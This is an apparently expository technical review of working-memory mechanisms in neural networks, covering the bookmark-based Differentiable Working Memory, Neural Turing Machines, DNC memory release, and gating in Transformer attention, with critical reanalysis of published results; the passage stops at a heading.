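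On the maze with Invert and NoOp runes, the LSTM agent scored 0.78, while the Transformer and S5 scored 1.00. Each rune appears in 80% of episodes, so an agent that remembered the cue and always turned the other way would succeed about 80% of the time without looking at the runes. The LSTM's five training runs all scored practically the same, as they would if they had all learned this shortcut. With a second type of rune that cancels the next one, however, the LSTM scored 1.00, so it can evidently learn some updates of this kind.

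In Color-Cubes, a harder environment from the January paper, an agent must find a cube of a given colour on a five-by-five grid and remember which colour is where while other cubes jump to new places. All five agents scored zero in both versions that require rewriting memory. The LSTM agent scored only 0.52 even with one cube and nothing to rewrite, so the zeros may have as much to do with learning to navigate a grid as with memory. The reward scheme alone can also lead to zero scores. Shchendrigin and colleagues calculate that, in a corridor with eight branches, random guessing loses more points than never choosing a branch. An agent that has not yet learned to read the cue therefore does best by standing still, which keeps it from learning what the cue is for.

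### Longer corridors and a memory with slots

The October paper also tested whether rewriting still works in longer corridors. The researchers trained agents on ten corridors of ten steps each, then lengthened the corridors without further training. The LSTM's success rate fell below 0.5 at 20 steps and reached zero at 30. Because an episode needs ten correct turns in a row, the first drop could come from a modest rise in errors. If the errors are independent, a success rate of 0.5 corresponds to 93% correct turns. Gates that leak slightly would produce this pattern, since a forget gate at 0.9 keeps only 4% of a cue after 30 steps.

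ALER, the agent that the paper introduces, held a success rate of 1.00 up to 30 steps. It adds ten memory slots to an LSTM. At each step the agent spreads a total writing weight of 1 over the slots, and each slot i changes by

new m_i = (1 − w_i) × m_i + w_i × x

where x is the new content. This is the familiar pair of gates, with a forget gate of 1 − w_i and an input gate of w_i. The difference is that the agent can direct the writing to one slot and leave the others almost untouched, however many steps go by. A slot loses content only to later writes on that same slot.

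Before the network wrote a new cue to memory, a probe could read that cue from the memory with an accuracy of 0.52, about chance. Afterwards the accuracy was 0.99, so the new cue had clearly been stored. Showing that the old cue had been removed, by the standard that Lewis-Peacock and colleagues set for removal in people, would also require testing whether a probe can still find it in any of the ten slots.

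## An external memory with gated attention: the bookmark model

The slots in ALER keep their content until a later write reaches them, whatever happens elsewhere in memory. Jayram and colleagues at IBM had built a network with such slots in 2018 to emulate human working memory. They called it Differentiable Working Memory. "Differentiable" means that all its operations are smooth, so gradient descent can train the network.

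A small recurrent network, the controller, takes in the input and produces the output. It reads from and writes to a memory array of N slots, each holding one vector. An attention vector w gives every slot a weight, and the weights sum to 1. When nearly all the weight is on one slot, the network reads and writes there, so that slot is in effect its current position. The network can also save a bookmark, which is a copy of the attention weights and not of the slot's contents, and use it to return to that position later.

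### What it takes from the Neural Turing Machine

Most of this design comes from *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014). A Turing machine is a theoretical computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. In the neural version, memory slots replace the tape and an attention vector replaces the head.

The Neural Turing Machine has two ways of finding a slot. In content lookup, the controller produces a key, and a softmax gives the most weight to slots with similar contents. In location-based addressing, the network takes its previous attention and shifts it to a neighbouring slot. A gate g mixes the results of the lookup with the previous attention before the shift:

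mixed attention = g_t × lookup weights + (1 − g_t) × w_(t−1)

When Graves and colleagues trained the network to copy a list, it wrote the items into successive slots, jumped back to the start by content lookup, and then read the slots in order by shifting from each one to the next. Shifting lets a network go through a long list without a separate key for each item, but one slip displaces everything after it. After training on lists of up to 20 items, the network copied a list of 120 almost correctly, but it repeated one item, so all the later items came out one step late.

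Jayram and colleagues kept the Neural Turing Machine's shifts and method of writing, but replaced its content lookup with bookmarks. They also used one attention vector for both reading and writing, instead of separate ones, because people appear to access working memory in sequence. Others have continued to develop the original combination of lookup and shifts, as in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026).

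### One time step

At the start of step t, the attention w_(t−1) is where the previous step left it. The network first reads from that position. If M(i) is the vector in slot i, the result is the weighted sum

r_t = Σ_i w_(t−1)(i) × M_(t−1)(i)

The controller then combines the current input x_t, its previous hidden state h_(t−1) and the vector r_t that the network has just read:

h_t = σ(W_h·[x_t, h_(t−1), r_t])

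output_t = W_y·[x_t, h_(t−1), r_t]

controls_t = W_P·[x_t, h_(t−1), r_t]

Training changes only the three sets of weights W_h, W_y and W_P. The controls that operate the memory are an erase vector e, an add vector a, and the gates and shift weights described below. These controls depend directly on the current input, so a command marker can move the attention in the same step it arrives.

Next, the network writes at the position from which it read:

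M_t(i) = M_(t−1)(i) × (1 − w_(t−1)(i) × e_t) + w_(t−1)(i) × a_t

This gives each slot another pair of gates, with a forget gate of 1 − w × e and an input gate of w. Suppose an entry in a slot is 0.8, and the network erases with e = 1 and adds 0.3. If the attention on the slot is 1, the entry becomes 0.3. If the attention is 0.9, it becomes 0.35, because a tenth of the old value is kept. If a neighbouring slot also holds 0.8 and receives the other 0.1 of the attention, its entry changes to 0.75. Blurred attention therefore leaves part of the old item in place and damages items in other slots.

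After writing, the network chooses where to start its next move. It can stay where it is or go to one of its bookmarks. With one fixed bookmark F and one movable bookmark B, the choice is

start_t = δ_0 × w_(t−1) + δ_1 × F + δ_2 × B_(t−1)

The three δ values come from a softmax. If staying and F each score 0 and B scores 5, B gets 98.7% of the weight.

A separate gate g controls whether the network saves its old position in the movable bookmark:

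B_t = g_t × w_(t−1) + (1 − g_t) × B_(t−1)

When g = 1, the bookmark is set to the current position, and when g = 0, it stays unchanged. Because the network uses the old bookmark to choose where to start, it can return to a saved position and save the one it is leaving in the same step.

The network then shifts its attention by −1, 0 or +1 slots. The controller gives each of these shifts a weight s, and a circular convolution applies them:

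shifted_t(i) = Σ_j start_t(j) × s_t(i − j)

"Circular" means that the slots form a ring, so a shift of +1 from the last slot goes to the first. If s puts all its weight on +1, the attention moves exactly one slot. In an example from Graves and colleagues, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the three shifts spread a single point of attention over three slots. Repeating the step leaves 0.66 of the weight on the middle slot.

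Sharpening counteracts this by raising every weight to a power γ of at least 1 and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

w_t(i) = shifted_t(i)^γ / Σ_j shifted_t(j)^γ

Sharpening with γ = 3 turns weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.002, 0.996 and 0.002. Jayram and colleagues found that networks with circular shifts seemed to need this step to train properly. However, sharpening leaves equal weights equal, so if the network divides its attention equally between its current position and a bookmark, each still has half at any γ.

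The formula for writing in both versions of the paper uses w_t instead of the w_(t−1) shown above. Their step-by-step algorithm writes before the attention moves, and the worked examples below follow that order.

### A small controller and a fixed starting point

The controller has only five hidden units, fewer than the number of bits in a single input. Jayram and colleagues kept it this small so that it could not serve as a second working memory. If each unit settles near 0 or 1, five units can represent only 32 patterns, while an 8-bit item can take 256 values. Intermediate values could in principle carry more information, but the units would have to preserve them precisely from step to step. To recall even one item reliably, the network practically has to use the external memory, so researchers can see fairly directly from its attention what it stores and where.

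None of the trained weights is tied to a particular slot. The controller produces the same few controls for ten slots as for a thousand, so the memory can grow without retraining. Jayram and colleagues used this to set the number of slots for each batch to the length of its input sequences. In the accompanying software, *Source code for miprometheus.models.dwm.dwm_cell* (Bouhadjar, 2018) initially sets every memory entry to 0.01, so the slots also start out identical.

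The fixed bookmark F always points to the slot where the network began. Without it, a network that had filled 1,000 slots could return to the first only by stepping back one slot at a time, because it cannot look up slots by their content. The movable bookmark could hold the starting position instead, but the network would lose that position as soon as it saved another.

### The Ignore task with "Overwrite"

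Suppose the network has to keep A and B, ignore P and Q, and then keep C:

```
input    # A B % P Q # C & _ _ _
target   . . . . . . . . . A B C
```

In the strategy that Jayram and colleagues call "Overwrite", the network moves forward one slot after every item, whether or not the item is a distractor. Only the markers trigger other actions. The network saves its position at %, returns to the saved position at #, and goes to the fixed bookmark at &.

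For this table, we assume that all attention is on one slot at a time, both bookmarks start at slot 0, and the network writes nothing when it receives a marker. "Position" is the slot the network reads and writes during the step. The last two columns show the state after the step.

| Input | Position | Move | Movable bookmark | Slots 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | 0 | Go to movable bookmark (0) | 0 | – – – – |
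| A | 0 | Forward to 1 | 0 | A – – – |
| B | 1 | Forward to 2 | 0 | A B – – |
| % | 2 | Save position, stay | 2 | A B – – |
| P | 2 | Forward to 3 | 2 | A B P – |
| Q | 3 | Forward to 4 | 2 | A B P Q |
| # | 4 | Go to movable bookmark (2) | 2 | A B P Q |
| C | 2 | Forward to 3 | 2 | A B C Q |
| & | 3 | Go to fixed bookmark (0) | 2 | A B C Q |

During the three blank steps, the network reads slots 0, 1 and 2 in turn and outputs A, B and C. Anything it writes in these steps doesn't affect those outputs, because it reads each slot before writing there.

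In this run, the network has replaced the distractor P with C, but the other distractor, Q, is still in slot 3. The network answers correctly because it stops reading before it reaches that slot.

Every item triggers a forward move, and each marker triggers its own fixed response. These rules depend only on the current input, so the controller does not need its hidden units to follow them. The bookmark can also behave in a more complicated way. In one training run that Jayram and colleagues plotted, it followed the attention through the kept items and stopped during the distractors, which requires the network to distinguish the two kinds of item.

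### The same input with "Skip"

In "Skip", the network moves forward only after items it has to keep. During the distractors it waits in the next free slot:

| Input | Position | Mode after the step | Move | Movable bookmark | Slots 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | 0 | Keep | Stay | 0 | – – – – |
| A | 0 | Keep | Forward to 1 | 0 | A – – – |
| B | 1 | Keep | Forward to 2 | 0 | A B – – |
| % | 2 | Skip | Stay | 0 | A B – – |
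| P | 2 | Skip | Stay | 0 | A B P – |
| Q | 2 | Skip | Stay | 0 | A B Q – |
| # | 2 | Keep | Stay | 0 | A B Q – |
| C | 2 | Keep | Forward to 3 | 0 | A B C – |
| & | 3 | Keep | Go to fixed bookmark (0) | 0 | A B C – |

The movable bookmark plays no part. The network needs only the fixed one, to return to the start for recall.

The table shows P and Q entering memory, although Jayram and colleagues describe Skip as not writing the distractors at all. Their formulas make it difficult to avoid writing them. The add vector is a weighted sum of the input, the hidden state and the vector just read, with the same weights for every item, so a network that uses it to store A will also add something that depends on P. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the addition must go somewhere in memory. The network can still remove P by erasing the slot when Q arrives, and remove Q when C arrives. Skip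 then amounts to overwriting within a single slot, and a distractor affects what is stored until the next item replaces it.

### Why Skip needs a remembered mode

To skip, the controller must also carry the current mode, "keep" or "skip", from one step to the next in its hidden state, because the current input does not reveal it. A and P are both random bit patterns, and only the marker at the start of a stretch shows which type it is. The network must move after A but stay where it is when P arrives, and by then the % marker has already passed.

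One hidden unit is enough for this. Let its value be m, near 0 for "keep" and near 1 for "skip":

m_t = σ(10 × m_(t−1) − 5 + 10 × [%] − 10 × [#])

Here [%] is 1 when the input is % and 0 otherwise, and [#] works in the same way. Starting from 0.007, a % raises m to 0.994. It stays at 0.993 through any number of items, until a # brings it down to 0.006. (The network also has to return to "keep" at &, in case the last stretch consisted of distractors.)

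If such a unit's weight on its own previous value is below 4, any difference between the two modes shrinks at every step, as the error signal does in a plain recurrent network, until the network can no longer distinguish them. To learn Skip this way, training has to find a large recurrent weight as well as the right shifts. This fits Jayram and colleagues' explanation that Skip is harder to learn because the network has to carry the mode along.

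They regard the hidden state as the only place where the network can keep the mode, but the formulas seem to allow one other. At %, the network could write a tag into a spare entry of slot 2. It would then read the tag at every step while it waited at that slot, and the vector it reads feeds into the same controls.

### How much room each strategy needs

Skip uses less memory than Overwrite. Apart from the kept items, it needs at most one slot for distractors, while Overwrite needs one for every distractor in the current stretch. If the memory has four slots and the distractors P, Q and R follow A and B, Overwrite puts P in slot 2 and Q in slot 3, then goes around the ring and writes R over A, so A is lost even after the model returns to the bookmark.

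Bouhadjar (2018), in *Differentiable Working Memory*, a master's thesis on the model, tested it with more items to keep than memory slots. With ten items and eight slots, the ninth and tenth items went into the same slots as the first and second. The network still scored 90%, and Bouhadjar suggests that it exploited similarities between the items that shared a slot. Chance matches between those items would produce the same score. If each shared slot holds only one of its two items and the network gives that item as the answer for both, one answer is fully correct and the other has about half its bits right. The four affected items then average 75%, and with the other six perfect, the total is 90%.

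### How the Differentiable Neural Computer releases memory

With bookmarks, the network reuses slots by going back to them, but it has no record of which slots are free. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Differentiable Neural Computer, a successor to the Neural Turing Machine that keeps such a record. Each slot has a usage value u between 0 and 1. Writing to the slot raises u, and only a free gate can lower it.

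Each reading attention vector has its own free gate f, which determines whether the network releases what it has just read. With a single such vector, the share of usage that slot i retains is

ψ(i) = 1 − f × (attention on slot i in the last read)

and its new usage is

new u = (u + w − u × w) × ψ

where w is the attention on the slot in the last write. In the Forget task, for example, the network has no further use for a distractor P once it has repeated it. If it read P's slot with full attention and now sets f to 1, then ψ is 0 and the slot's usage falls to 0, whatever it was before. With f = 0, the usage would remain unchanged by the read.

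To find room for a new item, the network sorts the slots from least to most used. The first slot gets a share of 1 − u, where u is its usage, and each later slot gets its own 1 − u multiplied by the usages of all the slots before it. If three slots have usages of 0.9, 0.2 and 1, the second gets 0.8, the first gets 0.02 and the third gets nothing. If every slot is fully used, the network has to free one before it can allocate again.

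The network can also use content lookup to find a slot to write to, and a write gate can stop it from writing at all. When this gate is 0, it keeps a distractor out of memory completely, which the bookmark model's shared attention does not allow. To recall items in order, the network uses a table of links that records the order in which it wrote to the slots, so the items don't have to be in neighbouring slots.

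### What stays in a released slot

The free gate changes only the usage value. P's vector remains in the slot until the network overwrites it, and content lookup still compares its key with that vector. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) identified this as a cause of errors.

In their example, the network stores a list, repeats it, and then does the same with the next list. Suppose it tags the first item of each list to find the beginning later. After repeating the first list, it releases that list's slots, but the old tag is still in memory. When it searches for the beginning of the second list, both tagged items can match equally well. A softmax then gives each the same weight, and the network reads a blend of the two.

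Csordás and Schmidhuber's repair applies the retained share ψ to the content as well as the usage:

M_t(i) = M_(t−1)(i) × ψ_t(i) × (1 − w_t(i) × e_t) + w_t(i) × v_t

Here w is the writing attention and v is the new content. When ψ = 0, the network erases the entire slot before writing again.

A partial release has much less effect than the formula suggests. The lookup uses cosine similarity, which measures the direction of a vector and disregards its length, so shrinking an old item to a hundredth of its size leaves it just as good a match. The item stops matching only because the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero:

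similarity = (key · content) / (length of key × length of content + ε)

If ε is one millionth, the product of the two lengths has to fall to about a millionth before the similarity drops by half, so the free gate and the attention must both be extremely close to 1. Csordás and Schmidhuber report that free gates tend to be almost 1 in practice.

Csordás and Schmidhuber tested the repair with up to 14 lists of up to eight items each and a memory of only 16 slots, so the network had to reuse its slots. The original network failed, and its outputs were blurred. A network with the repair and a sharpening step for its links solved the task perfectly. They think the original network could manage short versions by using a different tag for each list, but they could not confirm this because the stored vectors and lookup keys are hard to interpret.

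The repair mattered less on bAbI, a set of 20 types of questions about short artificial stories. There the researchers also tried masking, which lets the network compare only a chosen part of each slot with its key:

| Changes to the network | Mean error on bAbI |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9% |
| Wiping and sharper links | 15.3% |
| Masking and sharper links | 10.5% |
| Masking, wiping and sharper links | 11.0% |
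| Masking and wiping | 9.5% |

Most of the improvement came with masking. Adding the wipe to a network that already had masking and sharper links made no clear difference, since the results varied by two to four points between runs. One possible reason is that this network had 256 slots and so had less need to reuse them.

The bookmark model leaves old content behind too, such as the Q in slot 3 after Overwrite. The model finds slots only by position, so no lookup by content can retrieve Q by mistake, but the model would output Q if it read one slot too far. Relying on position also makes key–value lists harder to update. A new value for "visual art" should replace the old one wherever that is stored, but neither a one-slot shift nor a single movable bookmark can find the right slot from the key alone.

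## How reliably the bookmark model learned to ignore and to forget

Jayram and colleagues reported their experiments with the bookmark model in 2018 and again in a shorter conference paper in 2019. Bouhadjar's thesis gives the same main results, so the three works describe one set of experiments. In almost every training run, the model learned to ignore distractors and forget outdated items in strings of 100 items. On strings of 1,000 items, its scores were high but less consistent, and the published averages leave out the runs that trained less well.

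### Short training strings, long test strings

The researchers trained each of three networks ten times on each of eight tasks. The bookmark model had 1,066 trainable parameters (weights and offsets). The Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) had 4,792, and the LSTM, with three layers of 512 units, had about 5.3 million.

In the four tasks relevant to ignoring and forgetting, "length 100" below refers to the validation strings, which had five stretches of 20 items, and "length 1,000" refers to the test strings, which had 50 such stretches. The test strings were about 55 times as long as the longest training strings.

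A run counted as successful if its loss on the validation strings fell below 0.0001 within 100,000 training batches. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct bit, so the threshold corresponds to a typical p of 0.9999. This is stricter than requiring every output to round to the correct bit. A network that gives each correct bit a probability of 0.99 would meet that requirement, but its loss would be 0.01, a hundred times the threshold.

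These are the results, in percent of bits correct, where guessing gives 50%:

| Task | Network | Length 100 | Length 1,000 | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Bookmark model | 100 | 90.0 | 8 of 10 |
| Ignore | DNC | 69.3 | 50.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Ignore | LSTM | 56.1 | 50.9 | 0 of 10 |
| Forget | Bookmark model | 98.9 | 94.1 | 5 of 10 |
| Forget | DNC | 69.4 | 49.9 | 0 of 10 |
| Forget | LSTM | 55.9 | 50.5 | 0 of 10 |
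| Operation Span | Bookmark model | 99.9 | 99.6 | 3 of 10 |
| Operation Span | DNC | 79.2 | 53.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Operation Span | LSTM | 58.2 | 51.3 | 0 of 10 |
| Scratch Pad | Bookmark model | 100 | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Scratch Pad | DNC | 100 | 75.0 | 1 of 10 |
| Scratch Pad | LSTM | 71.3 | 70.0 | 0 of 10 |

The results were similar on the other four tasks. At length 1,000, the bookmark model scored 100% on Serial Recall (repeating a list in order), 99.8% on recalling a list backwards, 100% on rotating each item, and 91.9% on Reading Span. Over all eight tasks, 60 of its 80 runs succeeded, compared with 20 for the DNC and none for the LSTM. The bookmark model also learned fast, needing more than 10,000 batches only on Forget and Operation Span, according to the 2018 paper.

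### What the averages leave out

The bookmark model's averages at length 1,000 include only successful runs. Its 99.6% on Operation Span is the average of three runs, and its 94.1% on Forget is the average of five. Jayram and colleagues did not report these counts in the 2019 paper. When a competing network had no successful runs, they reported the score of its best run, which favours that network.

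Most of the runs counted as unsuccessful had learned the task at length 100, but their predictions were not confident enough to meet the threshold. The scores at length 100 are averages over all ten runs, and the unrounded score for Operation Span is 99.95%. Even if the three successful runs were perfect, the other seven must have averaged 99.93%. By the same reasoning, the five unsuccessful runs on Forget averaged about 98%, and all ten runs on Ignore got practically every bit right.

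We don't know how these runs would have done at length 1,000, but probably less well. Evidence for this comes from a companion paper by the same IBM group, *Using Multi-task and Transfer Learning to Solve Working Memory Tasks* (2018), in which Jayram, Kornuta and colleagues trained a related network to recall lists backwards. Its loss stopped falling at about 0.01. The network still recalled lists of up to 500 items perfectly, but at 1,000 items its accuracy was at most 92%.

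The network learned Ignore in eight of ten runs and Operation Span in three of ten, but so few runs leave the true success rates uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 97% for Ignore and 7% to 65% for Operation Span, so the counts do not establish that Ignore is easier to learn. A low success rate matters less if the researcher can retrain the network and keep the best run. At a 30% success rate, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one success.

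Meeting the threshold did not guarantee good results on the longest strings. The eight successful Ignore runs averaged 90.0% on these strings. The papers do not give scores for individual runs, so each run could have lost its place about four fifths of the way through recall and guessed the rest, or six could have been perfect while two scored 60%. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to use the model.

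Random slips at a constant rate are unlikely to explain the drop to 90% at length 1,000. If each step forward carried the same small risk of a slip, and every item after a slip were lost, a risk large enough to cause that drop would also lower the score to about 99% at length 100, where the model scored 100%. The errors seem to build up with length, as they would if the attention gradually blurred over many shifts.

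### Disagreements between the two versions

The 2018 paper gives the LSTM a score of 100% on Serial Recall at length 100, and the 2019 paper gives it 53.3%. The lower figure fits the other results much better. The LSTM scored 53.0% on recalling lists backwards and 52.2% on rotating each item, a task that differs from Serial Recall only in the order of the bits within an item. A network would score about 53.3% if it remembered about seven of the 100 items and guessed the others, which is plausible after training on lists of at most ten. Neither paper counts any of the LSTM's runs as successful, but that alone does not rule out the higher figure, since a network can get every bit right without meeting the threshold.

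The 2018 paper is also inconsistent about the DNC. According to its text, the DNC converged on Ignore in fewer than 20,000 batches, but its table of counts shows no successful run on that task. The text may refer to the loss on training strings, where all three networks reached perfect accuracy.

Neither discrepancy affects the bookmark model's own scores, which are the same in both versions apart from rounding.

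### The strategies that appeared

Jayram and colleagues published a step-by-step analysis of the model's attention and memory for Scratch Pad and Ignore, but not for Forget or Operation Span. The model's accuracy on the last two tasks doesn't show whether it erased the items it had finished with or left them in memory.

On Scratch Pad, only the latest stretch counts, and the researchers expected two solutions. In "Expand", the model would store each stretch after the previous one and move its bookmark to the start of the latest. In "Overwrite", it would return to a fixed bookmark at each marker and write the new stretch over the old one. The model always learned Overwrite, even when the memory had room for every stretch. In one run, after only 969 batches, it wrote five successive stretches into the same slots, 3 to 7.

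This is the clearest evidence in either paper that a network learned to replace outdated items, because nothing in the task or the memory size forced it to. The replacement can still be incomplete. When a long stretch is followed by a shorter one, the end of the long stretch stays in memory.

The researchers' explanation is that Overwrite is simpler to learn. The model returns to the fixed bookmark after either marker and moves forward one slot after everything else, so it does not need the movable bookmark. Expand requires different responses to "store" and "recall". The saving in memory may therefore be a side effect of the model learning the simplest available solution. Overwrite also sends the model back to the same place at the start of every stretch, so small position errors cannot build up over 50 stretches. That may be why Scratch Pad is the only one of the four tasks on which the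 model was still perfect at length 1,000.

On Ignore, the model learned Overwrite in one run with ample memory and Skip in another with limited memory.

One run changed from Overwrite to Skip during training. The researchers gave the model the same string at two points. After 1,757 batches, its attention moved forward through both the distractors and the items to be kept, although its movable bookmark already stopped at the distractors. After 17,685 batches, its attention also stopped at the distractors. Jayram and colleagues suggest that the model has to learn to shift its attention before it can learn when not to, and that it can reach a harder strategy by gradually changing an easier one.

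The explanation is reasonable, but it is based on two snapshots of a single run. The papers do not report how many runs ended with each strategy. Training also stopped once a run met the threshold, so a run that reached it with Overwrite could not later switch to Skip.

A model that runs short of memory does not always learn a better strategy. In Bouhadjar's test with ten items and eight slots, the model damaged both the first two items and the last two. No marker showed which items it could drop, and it did not develop its own rule for dropping the oldest. Bouhadjar thinks a person with room for eight items would have kept the last eight.

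### What the comparison with the LSTM can show

The bookmark model and the DNC had more memory slots for longer inputs, while the LSTM had the same 1,536 memory cells at every length. A thousand random 8-bit items contain 8,000 bits, so to repeat such a list the LSTM would have to store more than five bits per cell, without error, over a thousand steps or more. The companion paper acknowledges that the size of an LSTM's state has to grow in proportion to the input.

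The LSTM scored 50.2% at length 1,000 on Serial Recall, which has no distractors or outdated items. Since it could not repeat a long list even without interference, its 50.9% on Ignore is no evidence about whether it can ignore distractors. Its 50.5% on Forget is no evidence about forgetting either, because immediate repetition alone would have scored about 75%.

Scratch Pad is a fairer test, because the network has to keep only the last 20 items, or 160 bits. The LSTM scored 71.3% with five stretches and 70.0% with fifty. The 45 additional outdated stretches barely changed the score, so the LSTM seems to have discarded them easily. It would score 70% by recalling eight of the 20 items and guessing the rest. The errors probably came from the length of the last stretch, since the LSTM had never trained on a stretch of more than six items. LSTMs do very well on the flip-flop task, where they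 have to keep only a single bit.

### What the comparison with the DNC can show

The DNC's memory grew with the input, so lack of room cannot explain its results. Its scores at length 100 are the most useful, because it repeated a plain list of 100 items perfectly but scored only 69% on Ignore and on Forget. Switching between two kinds of stretch was evidently harder for it than handling a long list. At length 1,000 it scored 64.6% even on Serial Recall, so its failures on the other tasks there are harder to interpret.

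Jayram and colleagues blame the DNC's complexity. In 2018 they suggested that its machinery for remembering whole episodes hinders it on simple tasks, and in 2019 they pointed in particular to the table of links that records the order in which it writes to memory. They did not test either idea by simplifying the DNC.

The training settings may also have affected the results. Both networks had the same limit of 100,000 batches, but the DNC's learning rate was 0.00005, two hundred times lower than the bookmark model's 0.01. Although the researchers chose each rate by its validation loss, the DNC's low rate may have left some runs unfinished.

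Networks with an external memory are also sensitive to how they are implemented. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, report that several public versions of the Neural Turing Machine trained unstably or did not reach the published results. In their own version, initializing every memory entry to a small constant made training about twice as fast as the next best initialization. The bookmark model's software initializes its memory this way. A rival network's poor result can therefore come from its implementation as well as its design.

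### Whether the bookmarks made the difference

The bookmark model differs from the LSTM and the DNC in many ways, so its lead over them does not show which part was responsible. The natural comparison would have been the Neural Turing Machine, the most similar model, which has content lookup instead of bookmarks, but neither the 2018 nor the 2019 paper includes it.

In the companion paper, Jayram and colleagues trained networks on five tasks without distractors, using lists of up to 20 items, and tested them on lists of 1,000. The Neural Turing Machine scored 100% on four of the tasks: recalling a list forwards, recalling it backwards, recalling every other item, and judging whether two lists are equal. The DNC did not score above 66% on any of these four. These scores are from the best of ten runs, and only one run of the Neural Turing Machine succeeded at judging whether two lists are equal.

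The paper's own network, which has the same kind of shifts but no content lookup or movable bookmark, scored 100% on all five. So moving through memory one slot at a time seems to be enough for length generalisation when there is nothing to ignore or forget, and it probably explains much of the bookmark model's lead over the DNC.

Bookmarks may well help on tasks with distractors. The companion paper leaves such tasks for later work because the network would have to suspend the main list, deal with the interruption and then return to where it left off. A bookmark provides a way to return, but a content lookup might too, if the network learned to tag the place where it stopped.

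To settle the matter, someone would have to train the bookmark model on Ignore and Forget without its movable bookmark, and train a Neural Turing Machine alongside it. Neither paper reports such a test. An ablation study normally removes parts of a network, but Bouhadjar's "ablation study" changed only the number of slots. The published code, *Source code for miprometheus.models.dwm.dwm_model* (Bouhadjar, Jayram and Kornuta, 2018), has a setting for content lookup, so part of the experiment would take little programming.

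### A model and tasks that fit each other

The network and several of its tests came from the same researchers. The tasks require recalling items in the order they arrived, and the model steps through its memory in order. Recall begins at the first item, or on Scratch Pad at the start of the latest stretch, and the fixed bookmark gives the model a place to return to. The good results show that these parts work together as intended, but they are weaker evidence that the model would cope with a task that required finding an item by its content.

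The markers make the tasks easier in another way, because the network has to learn only what to do at each one. It never has to judge from an item itself whether it is relevant, as a reader of ordinary text must. It couldn't do so anyway, since the distractors and the items to keep are all random bits. The tasks therefore test little besides whether a network can carry out a command to ignore or replace something.

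One possible objection is that the three networks differ enormously in size. Jayram and colleagues reply that a "fair comparison simply made no sense", because LSTMs and DNCs with fewer parameters could not learn the tasks even at the training lengths. This is a good reason not to insist on equal numbers of parameters, although they did not publish the smaller networks' scores. Their answer does not address the LSTM's fixed state or the absence of the Neural Turing Machine.

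### Replications and later uses

No other group appears to have published a replication of these results or used the bookmark model on new tasks. IBM's researchers released the model and the tasks in MI-Prometheus, a framework they built partly to make experiments reproducible. But Marois's *Research* page in the framework's documentation, which collects instructions for repeating published experiments, lists only a different paper.

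A recent method has a very similar name but does not test whether the 2018 results hold up. In *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust a small set of extra weights in a language model while it reads a long document. A controller decides which parts of the document get the most adjustment steps. The method has no bookmarks or memory slots, and they tested it on summarizing documents and answering questions about them.

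## What ordinary attention learns, and its rare errors

Researchers built gates into the LSTM and the bookmark model. An ordinary Transformer has no gates and can control only how much attention each stored token receives. Traylor and colleagues used the reference-back task, with its two registers and its "store" and "ignore" instructions, to test whether training would make this attention work like a gate.

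Their Transformer had two layers with two attention heads each. A head is a separate attention operation with its own queries, keys and values. The researchers left out the processing that usually follows attention in each layer, which made the network easier to analyse. Each string had ten steps, and they trained the network on 100,000 strings, going through the full set 60 times. After a small search over training settings, they chose a network that got every answer right on 1,000 new strings and examined how it did so.

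### Keys as input gates, queries as output gates

In each step, the symbol comes after the instruction and the register, so the first-layer heads combine all three in one vector at the symbol's position. In the network that Traylor and colleagues examined, 85.8% of the first layer's attention went to tokens from the same step. The second layer computes a key from this combined vector.

A simplified example shows how such a key can work as a gate. Suppose that each key has two entries, one per register, and that an entry is 1 only if the step stores a symbol in that register. To answer a question about register 0, the network uses the query (5, 0):

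| Step | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| store, register 0, symbol 5 | (1, 0) | 5 |
| store, register 1, symbol 3 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| ignore, register 1, symbol 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| ignore, register 0, symbol 5 (current step) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Without the division by √d, the softmax gives the first step 98% of the weight. The network reads symbol 5 from that step, compares it with the current symbol and outputs "same".

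The keys for the two "ignore" steps match neither register. The symbols from those steps stay in memory, but no query retrieves them, so the keys act like a closed input gate. The query acts like an output gate by selecting which register's contents reach the answer.

The trained network followed the same pattern less exactly. In its second layer, "ignore" steps received 0.4% of the attention and "store" steps 86.8%. Steps that named the right register received 92.5%, and steps that named the other one 3.3%. The step that had last stored a symbol in the right register received 70.2%. If these averages cover the same answers, about a sixth of the attention went to other "store" steps, which could include outdated ones and the current step. This was too little to cause a wrong answer.

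This arrangement has no equivalent of a forget gate. A Transformer that predicts the next token computes each token's key only from that token and earlier ones. When a new symbol replaces the 5 in register 0, the old step's key therefore stays at (1, 0), and both steps match the query equally well. Later layers can't mark the old step as outdated, because the old step's vectors never include information from later tokens. The network has to use position to prefer the newer step. Traylor and colleagues showed that their network did prefer the newer step, but did not trace how.

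### Testing the gates by swapping signals

High attention on a token does not prove that the answer depends on it, so Traylor and colleagues used path-patching, a form of activation patching that changes a signal along only one route through the network.

In the example above, the right answer at the last step is "same" because the first step stored symbol 5. A second string is identical except that its first instruction is "ignore", so register 0 still holds its initial symbol, 4, and the right answer is "different". The researchers run both strings and record the network's internal numbers. They then rerun the original string, but replace the second-layer keys of the first step with those from the altered string. They leave all other signals into the second layer unchanged and let the network finish its computation. If the answer changes to "different", the instruction must have influenced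 the answer through those keys.

When the researchers swapped "store" for "ignore" in this way, attention moved away from the step in every test. Swapping the register in the key of the most recent relevant "store" step had the same effect. Making the same swap in an earlier, outdated step did not shift attention.

They also changed the register in the query. Attention then moved to the latest "store" step for the other register, and the network compared the current symbol with the one stored there, again in every test. The current symbol and instruction had no effect on the query, which rules out the cruder method of searching for any earlier copy of the current symbol.

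### How often training produces the gate

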